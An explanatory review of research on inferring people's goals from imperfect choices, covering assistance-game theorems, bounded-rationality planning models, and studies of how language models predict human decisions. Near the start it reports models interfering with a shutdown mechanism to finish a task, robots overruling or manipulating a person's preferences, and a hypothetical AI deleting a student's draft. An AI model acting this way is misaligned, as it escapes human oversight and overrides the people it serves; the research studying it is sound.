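Asking is better when q is greater than p, meaning that the robot trusts Ana's judgment more than its own. With p = 0.6 and q = 0.9, asking is worth 5 and booking is worth 2. If the robot becomes 95% sure that she will like the holiday, asking is worth 8.5 and booking is worth 9, so it books without asking.

If q is 1, the robot never does better by going ahead alone. Treating Ana as perfectly rational, though false, therefore has the practical advantage of keeping her in control. A more accurate estimate of her mistakes makes the robot more willing to overrule her. Armstrong and Mindermann call this the darker side of the argument that robots should not blindly obey irrational people. A robot might even gain by making Ana want something easier to provide. They compare this to a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and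 concludes from their purchases that they really like the products.

Benavoli and colleagues reworked the game so that the robot learns the person's preferences from her choices. In an earlier version, an irrational human always minimized her own utility, like the Ana who picks the worst fruit. They replaced her with a person who reasons well within limits. They prove that the robot always stays under human supervision if the person is fully rational. If her rationality is limited, the robot always stays under supervision only if it keeps track of how uncertain it is about her preferences. In the holiday example, a robot that rounded its 60% up to certainty would stop asking, because it would expect 10 from booking and 9 from asking. Even a robot that represents its uncertainty correctly can overrule Ana if it assumes her judgment is poor.

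These theorems are about robots whose only aim is to satisfy a person's preferences. They do not directly apply to current language models, which developers train in other ways. Benavoli and colleagues cite an experiment in which several models available in 2025, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with a shutdown mechanism so they could finish a task.

The holiday example treats Ana's rationality as a single number, but she may be more reliable about some decisions than others. She could judge well whether to book a holiday next month but badly whether to eat the biscuit in front of her. If a robot lowered q for every decision because it had seen her choose badly about biscuits, it would start booking holidays without asking her.

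## Models that allow for ignorance, temptation and failed plans

A robot with a model of why Ana chooses badly about biscuits could discount those choices and still learn from her choices about holidays. Some researchers have tried to build such models into systems that infer goals. They keep the inverse method but replace the noisily rational agent inside it with one that makes particular kinds of mistakes, so that the system infers the goal and the mistake together.

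### False beliefs and temptation

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) begins with the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets smoking, which raises the same problem as Ana's biscuits.

Their agent can be ignorant, believing for example that a closed noodle shop is open. It can also be inconsistent over time, because it discounts future rewards hyperbolically. A reward of U that is d steps away counts for

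U / (1 + λd)

where λ sets how steep the discounting is. With λ = 1 and d in days, $110 tomorrow counts for $55, so the agent takes $100 today instead. But $110 in 31 days counts for $3.44 and $100 in 30 days for $3.23, so the agent plans to wait for the larger sum. On day 30 it changes its mind.

Economists call such an agent "naive" if it doesn't foresee its own change of mind and "sophisticated" if it does. "Naive" has a different meaning in "naive physics".

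Suppose Ana wants lunch. A vegetarian café is six minutes away and worth 12 to her. A donut is worth 5, and the donut shop has two branches, one four minutes away on the route to the café and the other three minutes away in the opposite direction. When she leaves the office, with λ = 1 per minute, the café counts for 12/7, or 1.71, and a donut from the nearest branch counts for 5/4, or 1.25. She sets out for the café, and four minutes later she reaches the donut shop on her route, where the donut counts for 5 and the café for 12/3, or 4.

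A naive Ana goes in and buys the donut. A sophisticated Ana knows that she would do the same if she passed the shop, so she takes an eight-minute route that avoids it. When she sets out, the café by this route counts for 12/9, or 1.33, which is still more than any donut.

An observer who sees her end up with the donut can infer roughly how much she values the café. She would have gone straight to the nearest donut branch if the café were worth less than 8.75, and she would have resisted the donut if the café were worth more than 15. So she values the café more than the donut, even though she ate the donut. A noisily rational model has to attribute the same walk to a large amount of noise.

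Evans and colleagues compared their model's inferences with people's in similar scenes. In one experiment, 120 participants had seen the person on the map make two earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café, and they knew the person was well informed. They gave the highest ratings to explanations in which the person gave in to temptation or took a detour to avoid it. However, the earlier trips had made the other explanations less plausible, and participants only rated explanations that the researchers supplied.

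Another experiment left out this background and asked people to write their own explanations, 31 for the direct route and 40 for the detour. The three most plausible types of explanation for each route were the same for participants and in the model, and false beliefs and ordinary preferences ranked above temptation in both. One participant wrote that the person had gone to the noodle shop, found it closed and settled for the café. Temptation ranked lower in the model because it explains these routes only if the values fall in a narrow range, such as 8.75 to 15 in Ana's case.

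In the last experiment, participants saw a person make three trips, two ending at the donut shop and one at the café. The model gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café, and 54% of the 50 participants chose the café as the person's preference. This agreement is weak evidence for the model, because 54% is only 27 people, and 50 people guessing at random would split at least this unevenly about two-thirds of the time. The result is better evidence against the simpler theory that observers just count choices, because then most participants should have said that the person preferred donuts.

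All three experiments measure only agreement with human observers, and Evans and colleagues call for other ways to evaluate such models.

### Planning a few steps at a time

Ana may also fail because she didn't think far enough ahead, for example if she leaves her keys inside and locks herself out. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models people who plan a little, act, and then plan again. This is often resource rational, because planning every errand to the end would take too long.

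One of their test domains is a maze with three coloured gems, some of them behind locked doors. Each key opens one door and then disappears. The agent starts with a limited budget for thinking, which is the number of situations it will consider before it moves. The budget varies at random, with an average of 38 in the main tests. The agent considers situations one at a time and picks the next one by the softmax rule, which favours those on short routes to its gem:

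P(consider s next) ∝ exp(−(steps to reach s + estimated steps from s to the gem) / search noise)

When the budget runs out, the agent carries out its partial plan and then makes another. The estimate of the remaining distance can be crude. If the estimate ignores doors, the agent may head for a square next to its gem even if it has no way to get through to the gem.

The observer uses an algorithm called Sequential Inverse Plan Search, or SIPS:

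1. Create many hypotheses, each pairing a possible goal with a plan that is empty at first.
2. Extend a hypothesis's plan only when it has no action for the current situation, by running the agent's own limited search.
3. Compare the predicted situation with the observed one, and give more weight to hypotheses that predicted it well.
4. If a few hypotheses hold most of the weight, drop unlikely ones and copy likely ones.
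5. Where necessary, revise some hypotheses by trying another goal or by replanning from the point where the prediction went wrong.

The probability of a goal is its share of the total weight. Steps 2 to 5 repeat as the agent moves, so the observer never has to work out a complete plan for every goal in advance. Standard methods require that calculation, and the maze has about 100,000 possible situations.

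### What a dead end can reveal

In one example, the agent wants the blue gem, which it can't reach without first collecting two keys at the bottom of the maze. It ignores these keys, walks past the door to the red gem and uses its only key on the first door on the way to the blue one, which leaves it stuck.

To see why this still points to the blue gem, suppose the observer thinks the three gems equally likely at first. There is a 40% chance that the agent is too short-sighted to see the trap, in which case it opens that door if it wants the blue gem. In every other case it opens the door only by accident, and to keep the sum simple, suppose this adds nothing for the blue gem and has a 2% chance for each of the others. The probability of the blue gem is then

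0.40 / (0.40 + 0.02 + 0.02) ≈ 91%

An observer who assumes that the agent plans perfectly, with occasional slips, gives this action a 2% probability whichever gem the agent wants. The agent's most revealing action therefore leaves the observer's probability for each of the three gems at one third.

In the example, SIPS inferred that the agent wanted the blue gem as the agent turned towards the door. The noisily rational model still rated the red gem most likely. Another method, which assumes that a plan to reach each goal always exists, had ruled out the red gem but then went back to rating all three gems equally likely.

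Optimism can be informative too. In an example from Chan and colleagues, two rewards lie near a hole. Only an optimist risks going for the larger one, and that choice shows which reward is larger.

### Accuracy, speed and human judgments

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared SIPS on four tasks with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes noisy rationality. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first when given three-quarters of the agent's path, and its average computing time per step.

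| Task | Possible goals | SIPS correct | Standard method correct | SIPS time | Standard method time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a taxi passenger | 3 | 67% | 92% | 2.55 s | 0.16 s |
| Collecting gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 0.86 s | 154 s |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 91% | 56% | 4.15 s | 63.6 s |
| Attacking computer servers | 20 | 87% | 5% | 28.0 s | 1,069 s |

The standard method did no better than chance on the gems and the servers, mainly because its planning calculation never finished properly. When the researchers gave it the observed paths in advance, it scored 80% and 100% on these tasks. The low scores in the table are therefore stronger evidence that the method is impractical on large problems than that noisy rationality is a bad assumption. The times are only roughly comparable, since the two programs ran on different computers and in different programming languages.

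The method that assumes a plan always exists beat SIPS on all four tasks at this stage, even on imperfect paths, but took up to 30 times as long. Most of the tasks didn't allow irreversible failures, though, so these scores hardly measure what SIPS is best at. But the researchers gave SIPS an advantage by generating the imperfect paths with the same kind of short-sighted planner that it assumes. On paths from five human players, SIPS ranked the true goal first 79% of the time on the gems task and 73% on the words task, which suggests that it doesn't depend entirely on that advantage.

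In a small pilot study, eight people also judged the agent's goal in ten mazes, six of which contained detours or failures. Their average judgments had a correlation of 0.89 with those of SIPS and 0.51 with those of the standard method, even though the standard method was given information in advance.

*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) reported a larger test and distinguished mistaken plans from two other errors. In a mistaken action, the person does something other than what they planned, such as dropping a block. In a mistaken goal, they temporarily confuse their goal with a similar one. Someone who turns back for their keys just outside the house may have taken a mistaken action, but someone who turns back at the bus stop probably planned badly.

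In the gem maze, 18 people watched 16 paths. When an agent opened a door that left it unable to reach its gem, the viewers identified the gem at once, although they could see that the agent would never get it. The noisily rational model instead shifted towards the only gem still available without a key. Across all 16 paths, the model that allowed for mistaken plans and actions correlated with people's judgments at 0.87.

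Another 27 people watched agents spell words with blocks. One agent built "paer" and later corrected it to "pear". People guessed "pear" before the correction, while the noisily rational model favoured "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from "paer". The model that allows for all three kinds of mistakes correlated with people's judgments at 0.86.

Simpler models did slightly better on some kinds of mistakes. In the gem maze, for example, random action noise was enough to explain a few wrong steps. When Alanqary and colleagues asked what had gone wrong, participants noticed 81% of the mistakes in the maze and 70% of those with blocks, but correctly identified mistaken actions only 20% of the time. People can apparently infer the right goal without being able to say what kind of error they saw. This weakens the case that people keep track of three kinds of error, although the researchers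 asked only about the last two paths, and participants sometimes couldn't remember the details.

### Learning how people go wrong

All of these models depend on a researcher anticipating the mistakes people make. Suppose a student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. An AI system that explains this by a preference for immediate rewards may conclude that she enjoys writing all night. It might then delete her draft so that she can do it again.

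In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn people's biases from data. They trained a neural network to predict how a simulated person turns rewards into actions, then searched for the rewards that would make the network produce the actions they observed. Since behaviour alone cannot separate biases from rewards, they had to add assumptions. In one version, they trained the network on 7,000 mazes where they knew the person's rewards, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. In another, they knew none of the rewards, so they began by assuming that the person was rational, then adjusted the network and the inferred rewards together.

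They simulated optimal, short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident and time-inconsistent people, with and without random noise. To score each method, they had a planner act on the inferred rewards and measured what fraction of the maximum true reward the planner obtained.

| Method | Average over all simulated people | Optimal people only |
|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimality | 67% | 87% |
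| Network that assumes noisy rationality | 80% | 74% |
| Network that learns from known rewards | 90% | 87% |
| Network that starts from rationality and adjusts | 85–86% | 86–89% |
| Exact calculation that assumes rationality | 72% | 98% |

Learning people's biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones. Shah and colleagues were still disappointed, because when people acted optimally, a network lost more by planning imprecisely than it gained by being flexible. But the exact calculation did well only when its assumption about people was nearly right. When people were noisily rational, it obtained 9% of the possible reward, while the network that learned from known rewards obtained 91%.

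The researchers also removed the starting assumption of rationality. One network without it predicted 72% of an optimal person's actions in altered mazes, more than any other method. The versions that kept the assumption predicted at most 64%. But acting on the rewards this network inferred yielded only 2.6% of the possible reward. An engineer who chose the system that best predicted behaviour would therefore have picked one that was almost useless for inferring what the person wanted.

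### People as routines

For some purposes, it is enough to predict what a person will do without knowing their goals. A driver approaching a crossing needs to know whether a pedestrian will wait for the green light, not where she is going or why. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) therefore represents people as short computer programs, such as "wait for the green light, then go". Its system, ROTE, uses a language model to write many programs that might explain a person's behaviour so far. It then uses Bayes' rule to weight each program by how well it fits that behaviour, and predicts the next action from the most probable programs.

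Ten people acted out simple routines in a grid world, such as patrolling clockwise. Another 25 people watched the first 20 steps and predicted the next five. ROTE predicted the next step about as accurately as the observers, and better than the other AI methods tested. It did better than people on repetitive routines, such as moving up when possible and otherwise down, but worse on clockwise patrols and when someone had a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

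The test favoured routines, because the researchers had asked the actors to follow them. Jha and colleagues also claim only to predict actions, which isn't enough to help someone whose routine breaks down. The program "at three o'clock, walk to the farther café" may predict Ana's actions perfectly for months, but if that café closes, an assistant can't use it to decide whether to suggest the nearer café, better coffee elsewhere or just a walk.

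### Deciding whom to watch and what to build

Two studies from 2026 used inferred goals to make decisions. In *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) studied when people choose to learn by watching someone else. Participants had to reach a treasure chest, sometimes behind a barrier that they could pass only with an amulet from the right wizard. They lost 3 points for each step they took, 5 for each wizard they tried and 1 for each step they watched another character take. That character might know which wizard had the amulet but might also want a different chest.

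Say that guessing the wrong wizard would waste 20 points and that there are two wizards to choose from. Acting now wastes 10 points on average. Watching for four steps reveals the right wizard if the other character needs the amulet, which has probability p, and reveals nothing otherwise. The expected cost of watching is

4 + (1 − p) × 10

This is less than 10 only if p is above 0.4, so the player needs to estimate the other character's goal before deciding whether to keep watching.

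Ying and colleagues recruited 321 people for four experiments and analysed data from 298. Their model inferred the other characters' goals and beliefs with a method derived from SIPS, then weighed the cost of watching as above. Its predictions of how long people would watch agreed with their behaviour at 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement. Versions without the goal inference, the weighing of costs or both reached at most 0.21. The researchers had fixed the model's settings in advance, which makes the result more convincing. However, people watched more than the model predicted, perhaps out of curiosity or caution.

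The study doesn't test whether inverse planning can handle mistakes. The model treated the other characters as near-optimal planners, and the experts among them did take the best route. The novices followed a simple rule to search for the amulet, and people sometimes preferred to watch them. On a map with few wizards, for instance, a novice's next move could quickly show whether the wizard it had just visited had the amulet.

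Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals*, applied a similar idea to a robot arm. A person and the robot built a structure together from nine coloured pieces, but each knew only what the structure should look like from their own side. For each of four views the person might have, a language model predicted what the person would do, then compared its predictions with what the person had done. Each view started with a probability of 25%, and the correct view's probability rose on average after each of the two updates.

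Five graduate students worked with three versions of the robot:

| Robot | Average steps | Trust score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Language model that infers the person's goal | 5.2 | 84.9 |
| Same language model without goal inference | 6.4 | 81.1 |
| Policy trained by reinforcement learning | 10.2 | 57.1 |

All five people finished with the first two robots, but four gave up on the third, so its 10.2 steps are not a completion time. A difference of 1.2 steps among five people is very weak evidence that inferring goals helped. The third robot's failure is more striking, since two copies of its kind of policy solved the task in all ten simulated trials. The robot had learned to work with a partner trained in the same way, and people probably behaved differently. Using a language model as the forward model avoids this training but leaves unstated what the robot assumes about human rationality.

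### Telling errors from preferences

Each kind of mistake added to a model gives the observer another way to explain the same act. In the block experiment, the full model had five adjustable quantities and the noisily rational model had one. Alanqary and colleagues found that the full model did better across nearly all the settings they tried, so its success probably wasn't due to careful tuning. Bayes' rule also reduces the problem, because it gives less probability to an explanation that fits only under special conditions. But several explanations often remain plausible, and the right help can depend on which is true. If Ana ends up at the more distant donut branch, she may not know about the nearer one, in which case an assistant should tell her about it. She may like this one better, in which case it should leave her alone. Or she may have given in to temptation on her way to the café,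 in which case it should perhaps suggest another route.

Repeated choices can help distinguish between these explanations if something changes from one choice to the next. Once Ana knows about the nearer branch, ignorance no longer explains why she walks to the farther one. If she orders the café's lunch when she has to choose a day ahead, temptation becomes a more likely explanation than a taste for donuts.

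Corrections also help an observer infer an agent's goal. When the agent rebuilt "paer" as "pear", it showed that the first spelling was an error, which an observer could not have learned from a single snapshot of the blocks.

Deliberation time could improve inferences in a model like SIPS, which includes a budget for thinking but uses only the agent's movements as evidence. Suppose the agent in the maze pauses for a long time before using its key, so the observer lowers the chance that it is short-sighted from 40% to 5%. The probability that it wants the blue gem falls from 91% to 0.05 / 0.09, or about 56%. But a pause is ambiguous, because the player may have been looking at her phone. The observer needs some idea of how long she usually takes.

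People can also say what they are trying to do. The construction robot used what its partners said to estimate their goals, but Mangalindan and colleagues didn't test speech separately, so we don't know how much it helped. Speech should help most when errors in what people say have different causes from errors in what they do. A player who plans badly with keys still knows which gem she wants, so an observer can ask her. Asking Ana whether she wants a biscuit while she is looking at the plate is less useful, because the temptation that makes her reach for one may also affect her answer.

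## What language models assume about human choices

The construction robot used a language model to predict its partner's next move, but no engineer gave that model an assumption about human rationality. Any assumption it makes came from text and later training. Researchers compare a model's predictions with what people do to find out what it assumes.

Liu and colleagues made this comparison with five models available in 2024. They tested the forward direction with gambles and the inverse direction with choices between bags of sweets.

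### Predicting which gamble people will choose

Liu and colleagues took 9,831 problems from choices13k and asked each model which of two gambles a participant would choose. Sometimes the model answered at once, and sometimes it first wrote out its reasoning step by step. To save money, they tested Claude 3 Opus only with step-by-step reasoning. The table shows how often each model's predictions matched people's choices and how often they matched the option with the higher expected value.

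| Model | With people's choices, immediate answer | With people's choices, step by step | With expected value, immediate answer | With expected value, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | – | 0.58 | – | 0.76 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.94 |

When the models reasoned step by step, the answers of all five correlated more strongly with expected value than people's choices did (0.48), and the two GPT-4 models followed it almost exactly.

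Step-by-step reasoning raised every model's correlation with people's choices, but it also raised the average squared error for three of the four models tested both ways. The error rose because a model reasoning step by step gave the same answer every time, in effect predicting that everyone would choose the same gamble. If 60% of people choose gamble A, a prediction of 100% has a squared error of 0.16, compared with 0.01 for a prediction of 50%. The models therefore underestimated how much people differ from one another, as well as how far they depart from expected value.

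GPT-4o did more than calculate expected values, though. If its predictions' few departures from expected value had been unrelated to people's, their correlation with people's choices would have been about 0.94 × 0.48, or 0.45. The actual correlation was 0.61, so when GPT-4o's predictions departed from expected value, people's choices often departed in the same way.

GPT-4 Turbo's immediate answers were worse in a different way. The best description Liu and colleagues found was a mixture of two rules, one that used the stated probabilities and one that ignored them. The second rule treats a 5% chance of €100 like an even chance of €100. Because the same model made different predictions depending on whether it reasoned first, it is misleading to say that a model makes a single assumption about people.

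The pattern was similar when the models were asked to estimate what share of people would choose each gamble, when they were asked to choose for themselves, and when the prompt included a demographic profile of the decision maker. But when Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys, its predictions were less rational and closer to what humans had chosen.

They suggest that the models may have learned to overestimate people's rationality from books and articles, because editors remove mistakes and bad arguments before publication. The experiments don't test this explanation.

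### Inferring what people like

For the inverse task, Liu and colleagues had the models rank 47 choices by how strongly each suggested a liking for one item, an exercise taken from Jern and colleagues. GPT-4 Turbo couldn't rank them all at once, so the models compared them two at a time, making 1,081 comparisons per ranking. The items were sweets in one version and electric shocks in the other.

The shocks make the task harder. Someone who takes one sweet and gives up two others must like it a lot, but anyone would take one shock over two, so that choice is weak evidence of which shock they mind least.

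| GPT-4o's rankings | Correlation with people's rankings | Highest correlation with a rational model |
|---|---|---|
| Sweets, step by step | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Sweets, immediate answer | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Shocks, step by step | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Shocks, immediate answer | 0.51 | 0.31 |

The rational models in this comparison assume that people's choices are noisily rational and work backward from those choices to infer preferences. People's rankings correlated with the models' rankings at 0.98 for sweets and 0.93 for shocks. GPT-4o's rankings were closer to people's than to the rational models', especially for shocks, so it may share some of people's shortcuts as well as their expectation that others act rationally.

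The models' training data may have included Jern and colleagues' paper. Liu and colleagues shuffled the items and the order of the options, so the models probably didn't just reproduce the published ranking. They could still have learned from such papers how psychologists think people reason about choices.

GPT-4o was thus poor at predicting people's choices between gambles but very good at matching the conclusions people draw from others' choices. These results are compatible because the first compares the model with what people do, and the second with what people think when they watch someone else. If observers overestimate how rational others are, a model that has learned the observers' view will match their conclusions but mispredict the choices of the people they watch. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models match people's expectations of others rather than their actual behaviour.

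The only direct evidence for this conclusion comes from the sweets and shocks. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't ask people to predict others' choices between the gambles. They cite a 2006 study by Faro and Rottenstreich in which people predicting others' risky choices expected them to lean towards or away from risk as they did themselves, but less strongly. That supports the conclusion about the direction of the error, but people may still expect others to depart from expected value far more than GPT-4o did.

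### Whether expected value is the right standard

Liu and colleagues call the choice with the higher expected value the rational one. By that standard, Ana was irrational to refuse a bet that would have won her €60 or lost her €50, although refusing it maximized her expected utility. A model that predicted she would accept would have misjudged her attitude to risk, not overestimated her rationality.

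This matters more when the stakes are large relative to a person's wealth. With €100 and her square-root utility, Ana would pay about €6.70 to avoid an even chance of gaining or losing €50. If she had €10,000, she would pay about 6 cents. The participants in choices13k were playing for a few dollars at most, so ordinary caution about their total wealth explains little of their behaviour. They may have thought only about the money in the gamble, but it may not be rational to think that way. Overall, the forward results show that the models predicted people would be closer to neutral about risk, and more alike, than they are.

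The inverse task doesn't test the assumption that people maximize expected value. Choosing sweets involves no risk, and the rational models allow the chooser any preferences. They assume only that she tends to take what she likes better, which can be true of both a very cautious person and a reckless one. Liu and colleagues interpret their two results as signs of one consistent view of human decisions, but a language model could correctly assume that people take the sweets they prefer and still wrongly assume that they maximize expected value.

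### Newer models' own choices

The models in that study are now old. Several studies from 2026 tested newer ones, mostly by asking the models to make choices themselves.

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave gambles to 20 models and 360 Americans. The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, tended to choose the option with the higher expected payoff. For GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, the correlation between the model's choices and the higher expected payoff was 0.86 to 1. For conversational models, it was below 0.5, and their choices changed with the order of the options and with whether the problem mentioned gains or losses. Neither group chose much like people. Among the leading models, Claude Haiku 4.5's choices were closest to people's, with a correlation of 0.42.

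People's choices had a correlation of 0.14 with expected payoff, much lower than in choices13k. Ge and colleagues think this is because they used gambles on which people depart strongly from expected payoff. They built the whole test from three pairs of gambles, so it is better evidence that the two groups of models differ than of how far either group is from people in general.

Ge and colleagues compared versions of the same open models and concluded that training in mathematical reasoning is a key cause of the split. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues similarly found in *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) that models followed the axioms of rational choice more consistently when they could reason before answering. Their most detailed results come from a small model, Qwen3-4B. It treated probabilities almost exactly as stated and showed little aversion to losses, but it strongly avoided gambles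 with unknown odds, which its tendency to choose by expected value doesn't explain. When the prompt told it to feel mildly afraid, it never gambled.

Other studies found more human-like choices. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave older models classic psychology questions. On questions about beliefs, such as how to use statistical evidence, larger and more advanced models were more rational, and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly. On questions about preferences, their answers were more human-like, and Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four out of six. These results may differ from Ge and colleagues' because the older models had no comparable training in reasoning, or because the questions were different. A model whose training data often discusses a famous question may repeat the well-known answer, so Ge and colleagues avoided exact copies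 of classic problems.

Even when a model chooses like a person, it may do so for different reasons. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, asked 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, to choose between a standard and a premium version of many products. They varied the context, such as whether the buyer was treating herself or making an ordinary purchase. On average, the models chose the premium version more than twice as often in the indulgent contexts, and people's choices shift in the same direction.

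According to the theory that Sun and colleagues tested, people do this because an indulgent context makes them care less about price and more about quality. The researchers could measure both shifts in ten of the models by varying prices and descriptions slightly. Both shifts went in the predicted direction in only 26% of the combinations of model and context. The models generally responded sensibly to price and quality, so these results aren't just noise.

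A review, *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026), likewise finds that models' choices range between human biases and economic rationality. But these results don't establish what the models would predict *people* to choose. A model that maximizes expected value in its own choices may still predict that people won't, if it was trained on enough psychology. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o's own step-by-step choices and its predictions of people's choices both correlated strongly with expected value (0.90 and 0.94). Researchers would have to give newer models the prediction task too to learn whether their predictions also resemble their own choices.

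### Guessing a number in a game

In some games, a player's best choice depends on what the other players will do. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* reports that models including ChatGPT and Claude play such games "too smart" and lose, because they assume people will play more logically than they do. The report is based on *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025).

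In the game, each player picks a whole number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever is closest to a given fraction of the average. If the fraction is two-thirds and the others pick at random, the average will be about 50 and the best choice about 33. If they all work that out, the best choice is 22. Repeating this reasoning moves the best choice towards 0, so a low number suggests that a player expects the others to think many steps ahead.

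Alekseenko and colleagues recreated 16 experiments originally run with people and had each of five models play each game 50 times. In most of the games with published human averages, the models picked lower numbers than people had. Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that models tend to treat their opponents as more sophisticated than human players do.

That conclusion is about how models and people see their opponents. It doesn't imply that the models overestimate their opponents, because most people in these games choose numbers that are too high to win. In one game, students' average choice was 36.7. Someone playing against 17 students with that average should pick about 24, which is two-thirds of the average of all 18 numbers. The table shows the same calculation for four games with 18 players.

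| Opponents and fraction | People's average | Best number | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, 1/2 | 27.1 | 13.1 | 12.7 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| Students, 2/3 | 36.7 | 24.0 | 16.2 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| Economics students, 2/3 | 29.3 | 19.2 | 20.6 | 26.1 | 23.7 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
| Game theory conference audiences, 2/3 | 19.0 | 12.4 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 21.6 | 7.4 | 0.7 |

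Of the models' 20 averages, 11 are below the best number and nine are above it. Llama 4 always picked too low, as one would expect from the university's report. But GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini picked too high in three of the four games, which suggests that they underestimated how much people would reason. These results don't support a general claim that models lose by overestimating people, though they are only averages and the winning number varies from one group of players to the next.

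The numbers are also an imperfect guide to what the models expected. The prompt told each model that it belonged to the same group as its opponents and had the same skills and education, so it may have been imitating a student instead of trying to outguess one. And in a game with only two players, expectations shouldn't matter, because the lower number always wins. If one player picks 20 and the other 30, two-thirds of the average is about 17, so 20 wins. A player who picks 0 therefore cannot lose. Against economics students, the five models' averages were between 19 and 26, which shows that they misunderstood the rules of the game rather than the people they were playing.

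The models' expectations of people in this game depended heavily on how the prompt described those people. In a 24-player game with a fraction of two-thirds, Claude Sonnet 4 picked 8.5 on average against opponents described as scoring high on a test of reflective thinking, and 27.9 against opponents described as scoring low.

### A model trained on people's choices

Developers can also train a model on what people actually choose. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built Centaur this way. They wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, with more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people, including those in choices13k. Then they trained a version of Llama 3.1 to predict each choice from the text before it.

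Centaur was trained on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested on the rest. The score was the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the person's choice, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, which corresponds to a typical probability of 64%. Llama without the extra training scored 0.58, or 56%. Specialized psychological models, including one based on prospect theory, scored 0.56, or 57%, and Centaur beat them in all but one experiment.

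The new participants had done the same experiments as the people in the training data, so Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on experiments that differed from those. Centaur was trained on a game about spaceships that travel to planets, and it predicted choices well in a version about magic carpets. It also did better than the alternatives on a game with three options, after training on versions with two options or more than three. It predicted people's answers to logic problems, which the training data left out, better than Llama did, but there was no specialized model to compare it with.

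These results show that language models can learn to predict people much better than they do by default. Critics mostly dispute the further claim that Centaur is a step towards a unified theory of the mind. O'Grady, a journalist, reported in *Science* (2025) that Centaur can recall more digits than people can and produce superhuman reaction times. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur proposes no mechanism for thought, so it is at best a step towards a unified model of behaviour.

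The spaceship game illustrates the difference. Each spaceship usually goes to one planet but occasionally to the other. Suppose a player takes ship F, lands on the planet it only occasionally goes to, and finds treasure. A player who plans ahead will switch to the other ship, which usually goes to that planet, while a player who just repeats what worked will take F again. When Centaur played the game, its runs included both styles and mixtures of them, as people's do. Its choices can therefore match a planner's, but *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) points out that it has no explicit mechanism for evaluating the first choice by planning ahead.

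In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Wei Liu and Nai Ding (2025) raise a more practical problem by testing Centaur on experiments with the instructions removed, all the context removed, or the instructions replaced with misleading ones. People couldn't do the tasks properly without that information. From Centaur's performance, Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on superficial patterns in the data, such as whether people tend to repeat their last response or alternate. Such patterns could also hold for new participants in the same experiment, so Centaur's success with those participants doesn't answer the objection. It is less clear that they explain its success in new kinds of experiments, which Liu and Ding didn't address, as Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* notes.

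### From predicted choices to wants

Even if a system like Centaur predicted exactly how often Ana takes a biscuit, an assistant might still be unable to infer whether to order more. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument holds however accurate the prediction is, and Shah and colleagues' simulations included a good predictor that was almost useless for inferring rewards.

An engineer could try to use Centaur as a forward model and invert it, by comparing its predictions for an Ana who wants to eat less sugar with those for an Ana who doesn't care. This works only if Centaur's predictions depend on the goal in the right way. In many of the experiments behind Centaur, the instructions gave the goal, such as winning as many points as possible. If Liu and Ding are right that Centaur can predict choices without the instructions, it may not be using the goal, and inverting it would reveal little about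 what anyone wants. Even a model that used the instructions properly would have learned mostly from goals that experimenters assigned, which may not resemble the goals people have when deciding whether to eat a biscuit.

### Interpreting a request or a past choice

Ana asks an assistant to book her a train ticket. A fixed ticket costs €100 and a refundable one costs €115. She cancels one trip in ten, so the refundable ticket costs her 0.9 × €115 = €103.50 on average. An assistant that reasons like the models in Ge and colleagues' first group will book the fixed ticket, but Ana might prefer to pay an extra €3.50 on average to avoid the chance of losing €100. The assistant's own habits of choice matter here because it is choosing for her. If it behaves like the models that Sun and colleagues tested, its choice could also depend on whether a website presents the refundable ticket as a treat.

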